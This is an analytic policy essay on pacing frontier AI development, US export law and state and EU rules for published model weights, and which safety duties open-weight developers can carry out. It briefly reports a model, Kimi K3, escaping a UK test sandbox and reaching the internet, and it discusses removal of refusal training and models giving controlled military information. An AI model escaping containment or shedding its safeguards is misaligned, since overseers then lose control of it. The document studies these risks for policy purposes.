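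This advantage has limits. Customers' payments help to buy the chips for the next model, so a laboratory can't keep its best work off the market indefinitely. Internal use also carries risks. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. The company postponed its next pre-training run mainly to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its developers intend. Better security takes time but may protect the lead, because a competitor that stole the weights would immediately have the whole model.

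In his June essay, Amodei also proposes a more predictable way to restrict releases than the order that followed. He bases it on the Federal Aviation Administration. Qualified third parties would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release over those risks, under safeguards against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The June order was not based on a formal test or agreed threshold. Forecast International nevertheless suggests that Amodei's call for blocking powers could have weakened Anthropic's case if it had challenged the order in court.

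The argument about lost trust is much weaker against routine testing than against sudden orders, because customers would probably react differently to the two. Airlines buy aircraft knowing that a regulator may ground them, but they also know roughly what would lead to that. Graylin and Rosenwasser themselves favour regulation at home. They point out that China requires a security assessment before any public deployment and that developers had filed more than 700 models by the end of 2025, while the industry kept moving fast.

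Amodei and his critics also agree more about allies than they first appear to. He wants democracies to form a coalition that shares chips and the benefits of AI among members and denies chips to adversaries. A ban on all foreign nationals works against such a coalition because it treats a hospital in Britain the same as a laboratory in Beijing.

### Proposals to pace the frontier

A company that slows down alone may fall behind its competitors. Downes (2026), in a commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, repeats Anthropic's remark that a pause by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing. Proposals to pace the frontier try to avoid this by getting competitors to slow down together.

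Amodei doesn't mean a halt in training. He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have done so. His September essay sets out three steps:

- Each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for others.
- Frontier companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government support, because some forms of coordination are legally difficult.
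- Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

He says that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead. That claim depends on democracies slowing down by no more than their lead over Chinese projects, a condition in the essay that Bauschard (2026) picks out in *The Race to What?*. If American companies are nine months ahead, they can spend at most nine months on extra caution before a Chinese project catches up.

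But Amodei also hopes that slowing down could allow an extra year or two for work on alignment, and the lead may not be that long. In July, for instance, the British government estimated the gap in hacking skill at only four to seven months. To gain a year or two under his own condition, democracies would have to lengthen their lead first or persuade China to slow down as well. He wants to try both. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) again called for coordination with China while "holding the line on export controls", and *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei backs three bills in Congress to restrain China. The two aims are in tension because Beijing has less reason to agree to a slowdown with a country that is also trying to widen its lead.

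The November essay outlines legislation that would require pacing, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more powerful versions of themselves without human involvement. Amodei still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, proposed a different approach, in which laboratories would agree on limits to how capable superintelligence can become relative to people. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the limits could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and that a laboratory would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold would depend on whether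 people can still monitor what the models do. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which reflects how accurately a model predicts the next piece of a text, as a shared measure, and considers it the nearest thing the company has to an IQ score for models.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman write that commercial competition drives progress, gives people choice and helps prevent a concentration of power, and that countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems. They want to keep competition but set shared rules so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind, and they say OpenAI's own pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. They give no figure for the first limit and don't say who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

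A ceiling on capability threatens a lead more than a delay does. A laboratory that spends three extra months on each model can stay ahead of a slower competitor indefinitely, but one that has to wait at a fixed level can be caught by a competitor outside the agreement. If safeguards improved slowly and Chinese developers accepted no limits, the ceiling could erase the entire American lead. Perplexity would have one practical advantage, because anyone with a model's weights can measure it, provided that everyone uses the same text. Outsiders could check an open-weight Chinese model after its release, but they would need the laboratory's cooperation to check a closed American one.

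*How to pace the US frontier*, by the AI Futures Project, argues that regulation should ideally limit risk directly. Third parties would assess each company, and the government might require, for example, that each keep the existential risk it creates below 1% per month. A company with better safeguards could then move faster, so caution would be less of a competitive disadvantage. But assessors would have to estimate risks that nobody knows how to measure well, and even a 1% monthly risk adds up to about 11% over a year.

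Any version faces practical obstacles. Leicht and Singer (2026), in *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, explain that companies would first have to agree on what counts as paced development and how to verify it. The government would then have to remove legal barriers to coordination and bind companies that refused to take part. As of September, President Trump had shown no interest in this. Leicht adds that if one major developer stays out, almost as much risk remains. Singer notes that the science of verification is still early.

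Some critics also distrust the people who propose to set the pace. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to go public. A commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai describes Anthropic's safety narrative as a way to reinforce its market position. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason not to let it write the rules, but it doesn't show that slowing down is a mistake. Altman and Elon Musk, who run competing companies, both responded favourably to Amodei's plan, which is hard to explain if its main effect would be to keep Anthropic in front. They could still benefit, though, from a slowdown that protected all the current leaders from newcomers.

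Leavy (2026) argues in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* that the plan would benefit China. This objection is serious as long as Beijing refuses to join, and China's foreign ministry dismissed the September proposal as "fearmongering". The Fudan commentary also describes participation by both the United States and China as essential to a coordinated pause. Singer thinks China's refusal reflects current geopolitics, including opposition to American containment, and may change if Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models.

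### Three meanings of winning

Much of this argument persists because people use "winning" to mean three different things. Some mean having the best model, whether or not the public can use it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* criticises a common narrative in Washington that whoever first reaches something like artificial general intelligence (AGI) wins because of the strategic advantage it brings. AGI usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Amodei also focuses mainly on capability, because of the power he expects it to bring.

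Others mean having the most users. Open-weight models can do very well by this measure. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open-weight models received most of the traffic in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. But a large share of users may bring in little money, since a Chinese developer can earn nothing when an American hosting provider runs its weights.

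A third group judges the competition by who gets the most economic or military use out of AI. Graylin and Rosenwasser expect national success to depend on how widely and safely AI spreads into industry. They add that China refines roughly 90% of the world's rare earths and is on track to produce about 45% of global manufacturing value added by 2030. China Books Review's *Before parity* suggests that if Beijing doubts its control over frontier models, it may concentrate on putting good-enough AI into hardware "from the barracks to the factory floor". China could then get more use out of AI without having the best model.

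Amodei could reply that a sufficiently capable model would provide the rest, because it could design the drones and run the factories. Bauschard objects that a higher benchmark score doesn't produce drones, because somebody still has to find the minerals, build the factories, train the engineers and organise the military units. The disagreement is about how quickly capability turns into use. The best model matters most if that takes a few months, but a six-month lead in the laboratory may hardly matter if it takes ten years.

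The same restriction can help the US in one of these ways and hurt it in another. The effects below are described by their likely direction, not measured.

| Restriction | Best model | Share of users | Economic and military use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden ban on foreign access | Little direct effect, unless the laboratory's foreign staff lose access too | Foreign customers have a reason to switch | Allies lose a tool, and so do Americans if the company has to withdraw the model from everyone |
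| Short staged release | The laboratory keeps its lead and can use the model for research | Some customers may leave during the wait | Vetted users, such as security teams, benefit first |
| Long withholding | The lead may grow if rivals needed the outputs, or shrink if lost sales cut research | Open models gain customers | The government may still use the model, but most businesses can't |
| Chip controls on China | Chinese training slows | Chinese companies can serve fewer customers themselves, but others can host their weights | China has less computing power for its industry and armed forces |
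| Agreed limit on capability, without China | Chinese laboratories can draw level | Little effect until they do | American users have more time to adopt existing models |

Chip controls could slow Chinese developers' training while encouraging the open releases that win them users. A Chinese company with too few chips to serve customers abroad can publish its weights and let hosting providers in other countries run the model, even on American chips.

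A country can also have an excellent model and fail to use it. In June 2026, Forecast International reported that American defence contractors could not use Anthropic's products for Defense Department work because the department had designated the company a supply chain risk. The rule limited US military use of Anthropic's technology without reducing the company's technical lead over Chinese laboratories.

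### The facts in dispute

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much danger to accept for the sake of a lead. But the answers to four factual questions would settle much of it.

The argument about trust holds only if customers who would otherwise have stayed with an American supplier switch to Chinese models and don't switch back. Anthropic loses little revenue if a company downloads a Chinese model as a backup but keeps paying Anthropic. A surge in downloads could also come largely from people who never paid for a closed model. The withdrawal of Fable 5 is the most useful test so far because it was sudden and affected everyone at once.

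Another question is whether the gap shrinks, and the answer depends on which gap is measured. Naam and Curran's argument depends only on the public gap shrinking, since customers compare the models they can use. Amodei is concerned about the internal gap, because a government might use a model that the public has never seen. If slower releases narrowed the public gap but not the internal one, both could be right.

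The sides also disagree about how much Chinese labs depend on American models. If the labs rely heavily on distillation, withholding a model could delay them by months, but if they rely mainly on their own research, it would barely slow them and American companies would lose sales. Dependence may vary between labs, and it may change as Chinese labs improve.

The effect of restrictions also depends on whether Beijing keeps letting companies publish their strongest models. If it does, foreign customers who distrust American suppliers will have an alternative, and so will criminals who want to avoid restricted American models. If it doesn't, foreigners will be no more able to rely on new Chinese models than on American ones, although existing copies will remain in use. Beijing's recent behaviour is hard to interpret. After Washington approved limited sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing discouraged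 Chinese labs from buying it, even though it was better than the Chinese chips available to them. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude that China is not in an all-out sprint to AGI. Beijing may also be accepting weaker models for now so that American export controls matter less later.

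## How the law reaches published model weights

As of early December 2026, no American statute in force requires developers to get permission before publishing a model's weights. Export rules mostly exempt published technology, and state laws on frontier AI require documents and incident reports but not approval. The European Union has stricter duties for the largest open models, and bills in Congress would go further. But a law that covers open weights may have little effect on a company in Hangzhou or Beijing unless a foreign court can reach its staff, money or customers.

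### The legal basis of the June order

The Commerce Department based its June 2026 order to Anthropic on the Export Administration Regulations, which govern exports from the US. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally controls technology by adding it to a public list, which can take months. BIS can also send a single company an "is informed" letter, which tells it that a particular export now needs a licence. BIS had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), the June letter was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The procedure is very fast, and *License to Model* (HSF Kramer, 2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes.

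The letter fits its legal basis poorly. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one of the provisions the letter cites, 15 CFR 744.22, concerns military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The order covered foreign nationals from every country and did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Commerce also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security, which fits better but still requires an export.

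Sending a file of weights abroad is clearly an export. Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the US also counts as an export to that person's home country. For example, if an Indian engineer without American residency opened Anthropic's weight files in San Francisco, that would probably be a deemed export. Answering a customer's question with Fable 5 is much less clearly an export, because the weights stay on Anthropic's servers and the customer gets only the answer.

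Harvard Law Review calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat that exchange as a release of the model. In a 2016 rule, BIS said that potential access to technology is not a release if it does not reveal the technology, and it has classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A password for Fable 5 lets a customer use the model but doesn't unlock the weights, so Commerce would probably have difficulty relying on the rule for encrypted technology. Under that rule, if a company sends technology abroad in encrypted form, the export happens when it gives a foreign person the password or other means of access, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains.

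Commerce could reply that customers can copy much of a model's ability through distillation. Harvard Law Review counters by comparing models to ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers can read, but not object code, which computers run, even though an engineer with enough patience can work back from object code to source code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation shouldn't make chatting with a model a controlled release. The comparison may understate the danger, since a distilled model can be useful without being an exact copy, but that seems a better reason to change the rule than to interpret the current one as covering hosted access.

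Commerce could also try to control models' answers. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, so instructions for building a cyberweapon might qualify whether a person or a model wrote them. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* says existing law clearly covers such answers. It reports that models from four leading American developers all gave testers information that probably counts as controlled military data in at least one category. The testers used no jailbreaks, but they didn't build anything to check that the information was accurate.

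On this theory, the exporter is the company that gives the user access, and a jailbreak would not automatically excuse that company. The article does not cover open-weight models, but the same reasoning would seem to make a hosting provider responsible for the output its foreign customers get from an open model. The theory supports blocking particular answers more easily than withdrawing a whole model, but the June letter named whole models.

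In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein takes the bill as a sign that current law doesn't clearly cover such use. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the June order in court on 23 June. But *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) recounts that the government lifted the order within three weeks of issuing it, after Anthropic agreed to more safeguards. The courts may therefore never settle the question in this case.

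### Why export controls leave published weights out

Under 15 CFR 734.7, technology and software are "published", and generally outside the export regulations, once they are available to the public without restrictions on further dissemination. A model that anyone can download under the MIT or Apache 2.0 licence easily qualifies. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic might also have had a plausible claim to the exclusion. Its claim looks much weaker, because the public could use Fable 5 but could not copy it or pass it on. A developer can therefore avoid the export rules by letting anyone copy and share its model, but remains subject to them if it keeps the weights secret.

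The US has tried to control model weights once, through the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The rule added an entry to the control list, ECCN 4E091, for closed models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* explains that the entry required a licence for exports to any country and that BIS used computing power as a rough measure of capability. The rule excluded published weights because BIS judged that the benefits of open models then outweighed their risks.

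The rule also excluded closed models less capable than the best open-weight model, since an adversary would have no reason to steal them. Each stronger open release would therefore have freed more closed models from the licence requirement, so a Chinese company could have loosened American controls on American models by publishing a better open model. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before most companies had to comply. That left no entry on the list under which Commerce could have classified Fable 5.

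It is less clear whether BIS could stop an American company from publishing weights. Before release, the weights are unpublished technology, so BIS could send the company an "is informed" letter. The company could reply that posting the weights publishes them, which takes them outside the regulations. It could also invoke the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the Constitution protects computer source code as speech. Weights are a harder case because people don't write or read them. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) treats the question as open but even so recommends building free-speech protections into any licensing system. In other speech cases, courts have wanted clear criteria, short deadlines and quick judicial review, none of which the June letter offered.

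None of this gives BIS much power over Chinese open-weight developers. The regulations can cover some goods made abroad with American technology, but the exclusion for published technology also applies to foreign models. The regulations control what leaves the US, so they don't stop an American from downloading a model that DeepSeek has posted in China. Another article in Just Security argues that export controls on open models would be porous and could reduce American influence, and that it would be better to decide how to release each model based on its risks.

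Khawam (2026) accepts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers lose control once they publish, but thinks export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. Chips are an obvious chokepoint, because a company needs many of them to train a large model or serve it to the public. Hosting providers are another. Truth on the Market opposes export controls that fail to achieve their aims, but agrees that companies providing access are often in the best position to act against misuse. Neither kind of control would have much effect on a small model already on someone's personal computer.

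### State laws

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Every developer of such a model must publish basic information about it at release and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it.

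New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the same revenue threshold and a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and adds annual independent audits from 2028. According to IAPP's *A View from DC*, all three laws impose transparency duties, require incident reports, protect whistleblowers, and cap penalties at between $1 million and $3 million.

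SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to use, modify or copy, which covers posting the weights. But the law doesn't let California block a release. A developer can publish a risky model as long as it makes the required disclosures and follows its own framework. If DeepSeek were subject to SB 53 and adopted its December policy as its framework, publishing a frontier model without the promised safety margin could violate state law.

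DeepSeek may not be subject to it, because of the computing threshold. A common estimate of the computing needed for pre-training is six operations for each parameter the model uses on each token, multiplied by the number of training tokens. DeepSeek-V3, from December 2024, used 37 billion of its parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

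That is about one thirtieth of California's threshold. To reach 10^26 operations in pre-training, a model that used 50 billion parameters at a time would need about 330 trillion tokens, more than 20 times as many as V3. Newer models are larger, and reinforcement learning after pre-training adds to the total, so some Chinese models may exceed the threshold. But a developer that trains efficiently can come close to the capability of frontier models with much less computing power.

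SB 53 can apply to developers based outside California, but to enforce a penalty, the state would need a court with authority over the company and a way to collect. Alibaba has American operations and far more than $500 million in revenue, so it would be the easiest of the four Chinese developers to pursue if one of its models met the computing threshold. A company that only posts files online and has no office or assets in the US could probably ignore a fine.

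### The European Union's partial exemption

The EU's AI Act covers more models and gives open ones a partial exemption. Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. An open-weight provider is exempt from the first two requirements if its licence lets people use, modify and distribute the model and it publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. It must still adopt a copyright policy and publish the training-data summary.

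The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the figure in SB 53, although the provider can contest the presumption. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold because of its capabilities or reach. Providers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission, test the models for systemic risks and reduce them, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. DeepSeek-V3 would fall below the threshold by the estimate above, but a model trained with four times as much computing would exceed it.

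These rules apply to anyone who places a model on the European market, including a Chinese company. The Commission gained enforcement powers over such models in August 2026 and can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also require a provider to restrict or withdraw a model, though such an order would work much better against a hosted service than against published weights. Alibaba has customers in Europe, so it has much more reason to comply than a developer that sells nothing there.

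Under Commission guidance, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if its changes use more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so most startups that adapt a Chinese model don't take on its developer's duties. Slater notes that the EU's Cyber Resilience Act largely leaves out free software supplied outside commercial activity and sets lighter duties for some organisations that support open-source projects. The AI Act, by contrast, has a computing threshold that can cover a nonprofit's model if it is large enough.

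### Three bills in Congress

The current federal bills grew partly out of a June 2026 discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft would have overridden state AI laws, though less broadly than the ten-year moratorium the Senate rejected 99–1 in 2025. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan turned the draft's frontier provisions into the FRONTIER Act and introduced it on 23 July with four cosponsors, according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*. Trahan has since revised the bill, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

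The July text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) covers open weights but has no separate section on them. Under the Act, deploying a model includes letting others modify or copy it. The text lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", a change in how a developer deploys a model that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that first hosted a model and later published its weights, as Z.ai plans to do with GLM-5.4, might therefore need a second assessment. The text doesn't require a licence to publish weights.

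The bill also sets a baseline for marginal risk. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material danger of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. Developers need not count information that people can find in similar form from a source other than an AI model. A company therefore couldn't defend a dangerous release by showing that an existing open model gives the same instructions. However, another clause covers help with weapons only if it is "not publicly available", so a developer might argue that a free model makes such help public.

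The July bill uses the same 10^26 computing threshold as SB 53. Its main duties apply to companies that have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous three years and earned more than $50 million. Licensed independent organisations would assess how well "very large" companies, those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending, manage catastrophic risk. Officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. This makes sense if cheaper computing brings more small companies over the threshold, but it is a serious weakness if better training methods let developers build dangerous models with less computing, because covering those models would require a new act of Congress.

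According to Hashim and colleagues, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released. If release includes posting the weights, developers would in effect need a licence to publish them. The revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards, but like the other two bills, it would let the government block dangerous models. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

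The draft SAFE AI Act is stricter in other ways. It would require developers to meet government safety standards and make them liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Suppose an American company publishes a model, a stranger fine-tunes it to manage computer networks, and the new version breaks into a bank. Whether the company is liable would depend largely on whether the law treats the new version as the company's model. If the company had to pay, it would in effect be insuring users it doesn't know. One objection to the draft is that this would end open-weight release, since few companies would accept unlimited risk to give a model away.

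*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors' 19 November announcement of the bill's outline, doesn't mention open weights. Jacobs describes the power to stop dangerous models as targeted and meant for serious and immediate danger, and Beyer invited comments on the text. Neither statement covers liability for derivative models.

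A draft statute by Dean Ball defines anyone who fine-tunes a model as the developer of the fine-tuned version. This would make open release much safer legally for the original company, but a small startup might become responsible for a hacking ability that it didn't add. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would generally have left responsibility with the original developer unless the later company spent at least $10 million on fine-tuning. Slater's principle that duties should match knowledge and control would fall between the two, but it would often be hard to prove whose training caused the dangerous behaviour.

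The July FRONTIER Act applies to companies operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", which could include a Chinese developer with American users. It would face the same enforcement problem as SB 53. Ordering American hosts to stop serving a model would be more effective than fining its overseas developer.

### Bans and limits on Chinese models

Governments have mostly restricted their own use of the models. Texas banned DeepSeek from state government devices in January 2025, and New York and Virginia followed in February. The annual defence act, which became law that December, required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from its systems. Bills in Congress would extend such limits to other federal agencies.

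The state bans responded mainly to worries about surveillance and data collection. Those worries are a good reason to avoid DeepSeek's own app, which sends users' data to the company. They apply much less to DeepSeek's weights on an American server, because the developer never sees the data. The weights could still carry political bias or hidden weaknesses from training, so an agency might reasonably ban them too. But it would have to say whether the ban covers derivative models, including ones that American companies have renamed.

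Another tool is the Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need special permission to receive American goods and technology. Uren wrote in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* (July 2026) that the Trump administration seemed certain to add some Chinese technology companies to the list. Listing can make it harder for a developer to buy chips, but it doesn't forbid Americans to use the models the developer publishes. BIS listed Z.ai in January 2025, and Americans could still download the GLM models it released afterwards.

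Commerce has a separate power over technology coming into the US from foreign adversaries, under Executive Order 13873. In 2024 it used that power to ban the Russian company Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software to Americans. A similar decision might bar American hosts from offering a Chinese model. But Kaspersky had customers and contracts, while a developer that posts free files may have no dealings with the host, so Commerce would have to explain what transaction it was blocking.

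A Commerce Department order restricting Chinese models would also be open to challenge under the Berman Amendment, which stops the president from using emergency economic powers to restrict "informational materials". Courts relied partly on that limit when they blocked the first attempt to ban TikTok in 2020. Congress later passed a law that barred app stores and internet hosts from carrying TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold it, and the Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. A similar statute covering large American hosts of Chinese models would probably be more likely to survive in court than a Commerce order, but it could raise harder free speech questions if it also covered Americans who publish their own modified versions.

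Some proposals would reach beyond hosts and government buyers. In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley proposed banning all imports of AI technology from China. Talk of a ban returned in July 2026. In *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, Masnick (2026) compares the arguments for it to the arguments for banning TikTok, which he considers propaganda. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* argues on safety grounds for banning only models that fail a mandatory review.

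The article quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who objects that a ban would mainly stop legitimate American companies and researchers. Amodei makes a similar objection. But a ban on hosting would hinder criminals who lack the hardware to run the largest models themselves.

### A worked case

Suppose a Chinese company trains a model with 5 × 10^25 operations and publishes it in China under the MIT licence, for users everywhere. An American cloud company hosts it. A California startup fine-tunes it to draft contracts, using 10^22 operations, then posts the fine-tuned weights and sells the product in the US and France. The original model's training compute exceeds the European threshold but falls below the main American ones.

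| Regime | Chinese developer | American cloud company | Startup |
|---|---|---|---|
| US export rules | No licence for published weights | Sanctions and customer checks apply; it might be liable for controlled information in answers to foreigners | No licence for the weights it posts |
| California's SB 53 | No duties, because the model is below the threshold | No duties for hosting | No duties |
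| EU AI Act | Must notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | Few duties for a model it neither developed nor changed | Not the provider of the model, but must follow the rules for AI products it sells in France |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | No duties, because the model is below the threshold | No duties as a developer | No duties |
| Government device bans | Loses some customers | Must keep the model out of the systems the bans cover | Can't sell to those agencies if the bans cover derivatives |

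The MONITOR and SAFE bills could change the American rows of the table. If the MONITOR Act covered the model, the Chinese developer would need approval before releasing it to Americans. If the developer ignored the law, the cloud company could be the only party against which the United States could easily enforce it, and Congress would have to decide whether hosting an unapproved model counts as releasing it. Under SAFE, the startup would need to know whether it had become the developer before it could estimate its liability or buy insurance.

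The startup would probably still have no duties if the Chinese company had used 2 × 10^26 operations to train the original model. SB 53 counts the original training towards the size of a fine-tuned model, so the startup's version would be a frontier model too. But the law defines a frontier developer by the computing power that the developer itself uses, and the startup would have used only 10^22 operations. The Chinese company would have duties, if California could enforce them.

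If officials then found that the model was dangerous, BIS could write to the cloud company to restrict foreign users' access. It would have to defend two doubtful claims, that hosted access is an export and that the exclusion for published technology doesn't apply. Even if BIS succeeded, American customers could keep using the model, since export rules don't govern what Americans do with it at home. Commerce might try to stop the hosting under its power over foreign technology, but the startup could then run the model on its own machines, and its French customers could switch to a European host.

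## Which safety duties an open-weight developer can carry out

Lawmakers can give open and closed developers the same duties, but an open-weight developer can't perform all of them after publishing the weights, because some depend on a company controlling users' access to the model.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev et al., 2026), from Concordia AI and Z.ai, examines which of the usual safety duties depend on a company controlling access to the model. It starts from an earlier framework for frontier models in general, which handled intermediate risks by verifying users, filtering requests and answers, and overseeing where people deployed the model. It concludes that an open-weight developer loses all three controls. This conclusion is more credible coming from Z.ai than from a closed competitor, because Z.ai would benefit from rules that open developers can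 easily meet.

| Duty | Closed developer | Open-weight developer after publication | Who else can help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Can test the model with its filters on | Has done the test already, but users may have changed the model since | Outside evaluators |
| Published safety framework | Can govern the model's whole life | Can govern only later releases and its own hosted service | Hosting providers, with frameworks of their own |
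| Incident reporting | Can find many incidents in its own logs | Depends on other people to tell it | Hosting providers, researchers, victims |
| User verification | Can check customers when they sign up | Can check only users of its own service | Hosting providers, download platforms |
| Misuse monitoring | Can watch for suspicious requests | Sees only its own service | Hosting providers |
| Refusal training | Stays in place while the developer controls the weights | Works until somebody removes it | Makers of derivative models |
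| Withdrawal of a faulty model | Can switch it off for everyone | Can take down its own copy and offer a corrected one | Hosting providers, download platforms |

### Duties a developer can perform before publication

Testing is the safety duty that carries over best to open-weight models, because the developer does it while it still controls every copy. But the testing has to be more demanding than for a closed model, which can be tested much as customers will use it. Tse and colleagues want an open-weight developer to measure the most that a well-equipped team could get out of the weights after modifying them, since ordinary question-and-answer tests show only the minimum the model can do. The developer therefore has to build the dangerous version itself, under tight security, and compare it with models people can already use. OpenAI researchers did this for hacking and biology in 2025.

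This kind of test matters more as models grow. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that removing a model's safeguards increases its dangerous abilities more when the model is larger. They also want developers to retest a model whenever they change its training data, the tools it can use or how they release it. A laboratory that has tested a model for its own hosted service shouldn't rely on those results when it publishes the weights.

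Hosting a model first gives outsiders a chance to test it too. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, came out on 23 July. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, according to TechInformed. The agencies judged that K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access. Forkast dates the release of K3's weights to about a week before 1 August, so defenders seem to have had a few days' warning, though neither agency could stop the release.

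A safety framework can also commit a developer to take steps before it publishes a model's weights. For GLM-5.3, Z.ai first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then widened access and opened the API, and published the weights last. Tse and colleagues recommend this kind of staged or restricted release for intermediate risks and suspension for unacceptable ones. If the developer finds the risks unacceptable only after publishing the weights, it can no longer withhold them.

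An open-weight developer can carry out only part of an incident-reporting duty. It can report what it learns, but it has no logs from other people's machines, so a legal deadline may have little effect until someone tells it about an incident. In August 2026, K3 escaped from a secure test environment in Britain through a configuration flaw and reached the internet. OECD's *Chinese AI Model Kimi K3 Escapes UK Cybersecurity Sandbox* (2026) credits Frontier Security, not Moonshot, with revealing the incident, which caused no direct harm. Unlike researchers, who had a reason to publish that failure, a criminal who successfully uses a downloaded model has a strong reason to hide it.

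### Duties that need control of access

An open-weight developer can verify users before they download the weights. But one careless or dishonest user can defeat this check by passing on a copy, and a permissive licence allows any user to do so. Verification is difficult even for closed developers, as Anthropic found in June when it could not sort its customers by nationality.

Open-weight developers also have little ability to monitor how people use their models. Tse and colleagues suggest indirect methods, such as studying abuse of similar hosted models to guess how people use downloaded ones, or watching the modified versions that people post publicly. Developers can also put a hidden signature in the weights so that investigators can trace a derivative model to its source. Determined users can defeat these signatures, and a signature that survives is useful only after somebody has found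 the model. None of these methods lets the developer see an attack in progress and stop it.

Withdrawal is the hardest safety duty for an open-weight developer to replace. If a closed developer discovers that its model writes a subtle security flaw into certain programs, it can correct the model once and every customer gets the new version. An open-weight developer can publish corrected weights, but each hosting provider and each company with its own copy has to choose to install them. Those that built derivative models may have to repeat their training. If many products depend on the same few open models, the flaw can stay in all of them for years.

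### Refusal training and why it wears off

Refusal training teaches a model to decline dangerous requests. Its effects are part of the released weights, so it still helps prevent misuse by users who don't modify the model. But some people remove it deliberately, and companies sometimes weaken it by accident when they train the model further for a harmless purpose. A skilled team can also share a modified version with people who couldn't have made it themselves.

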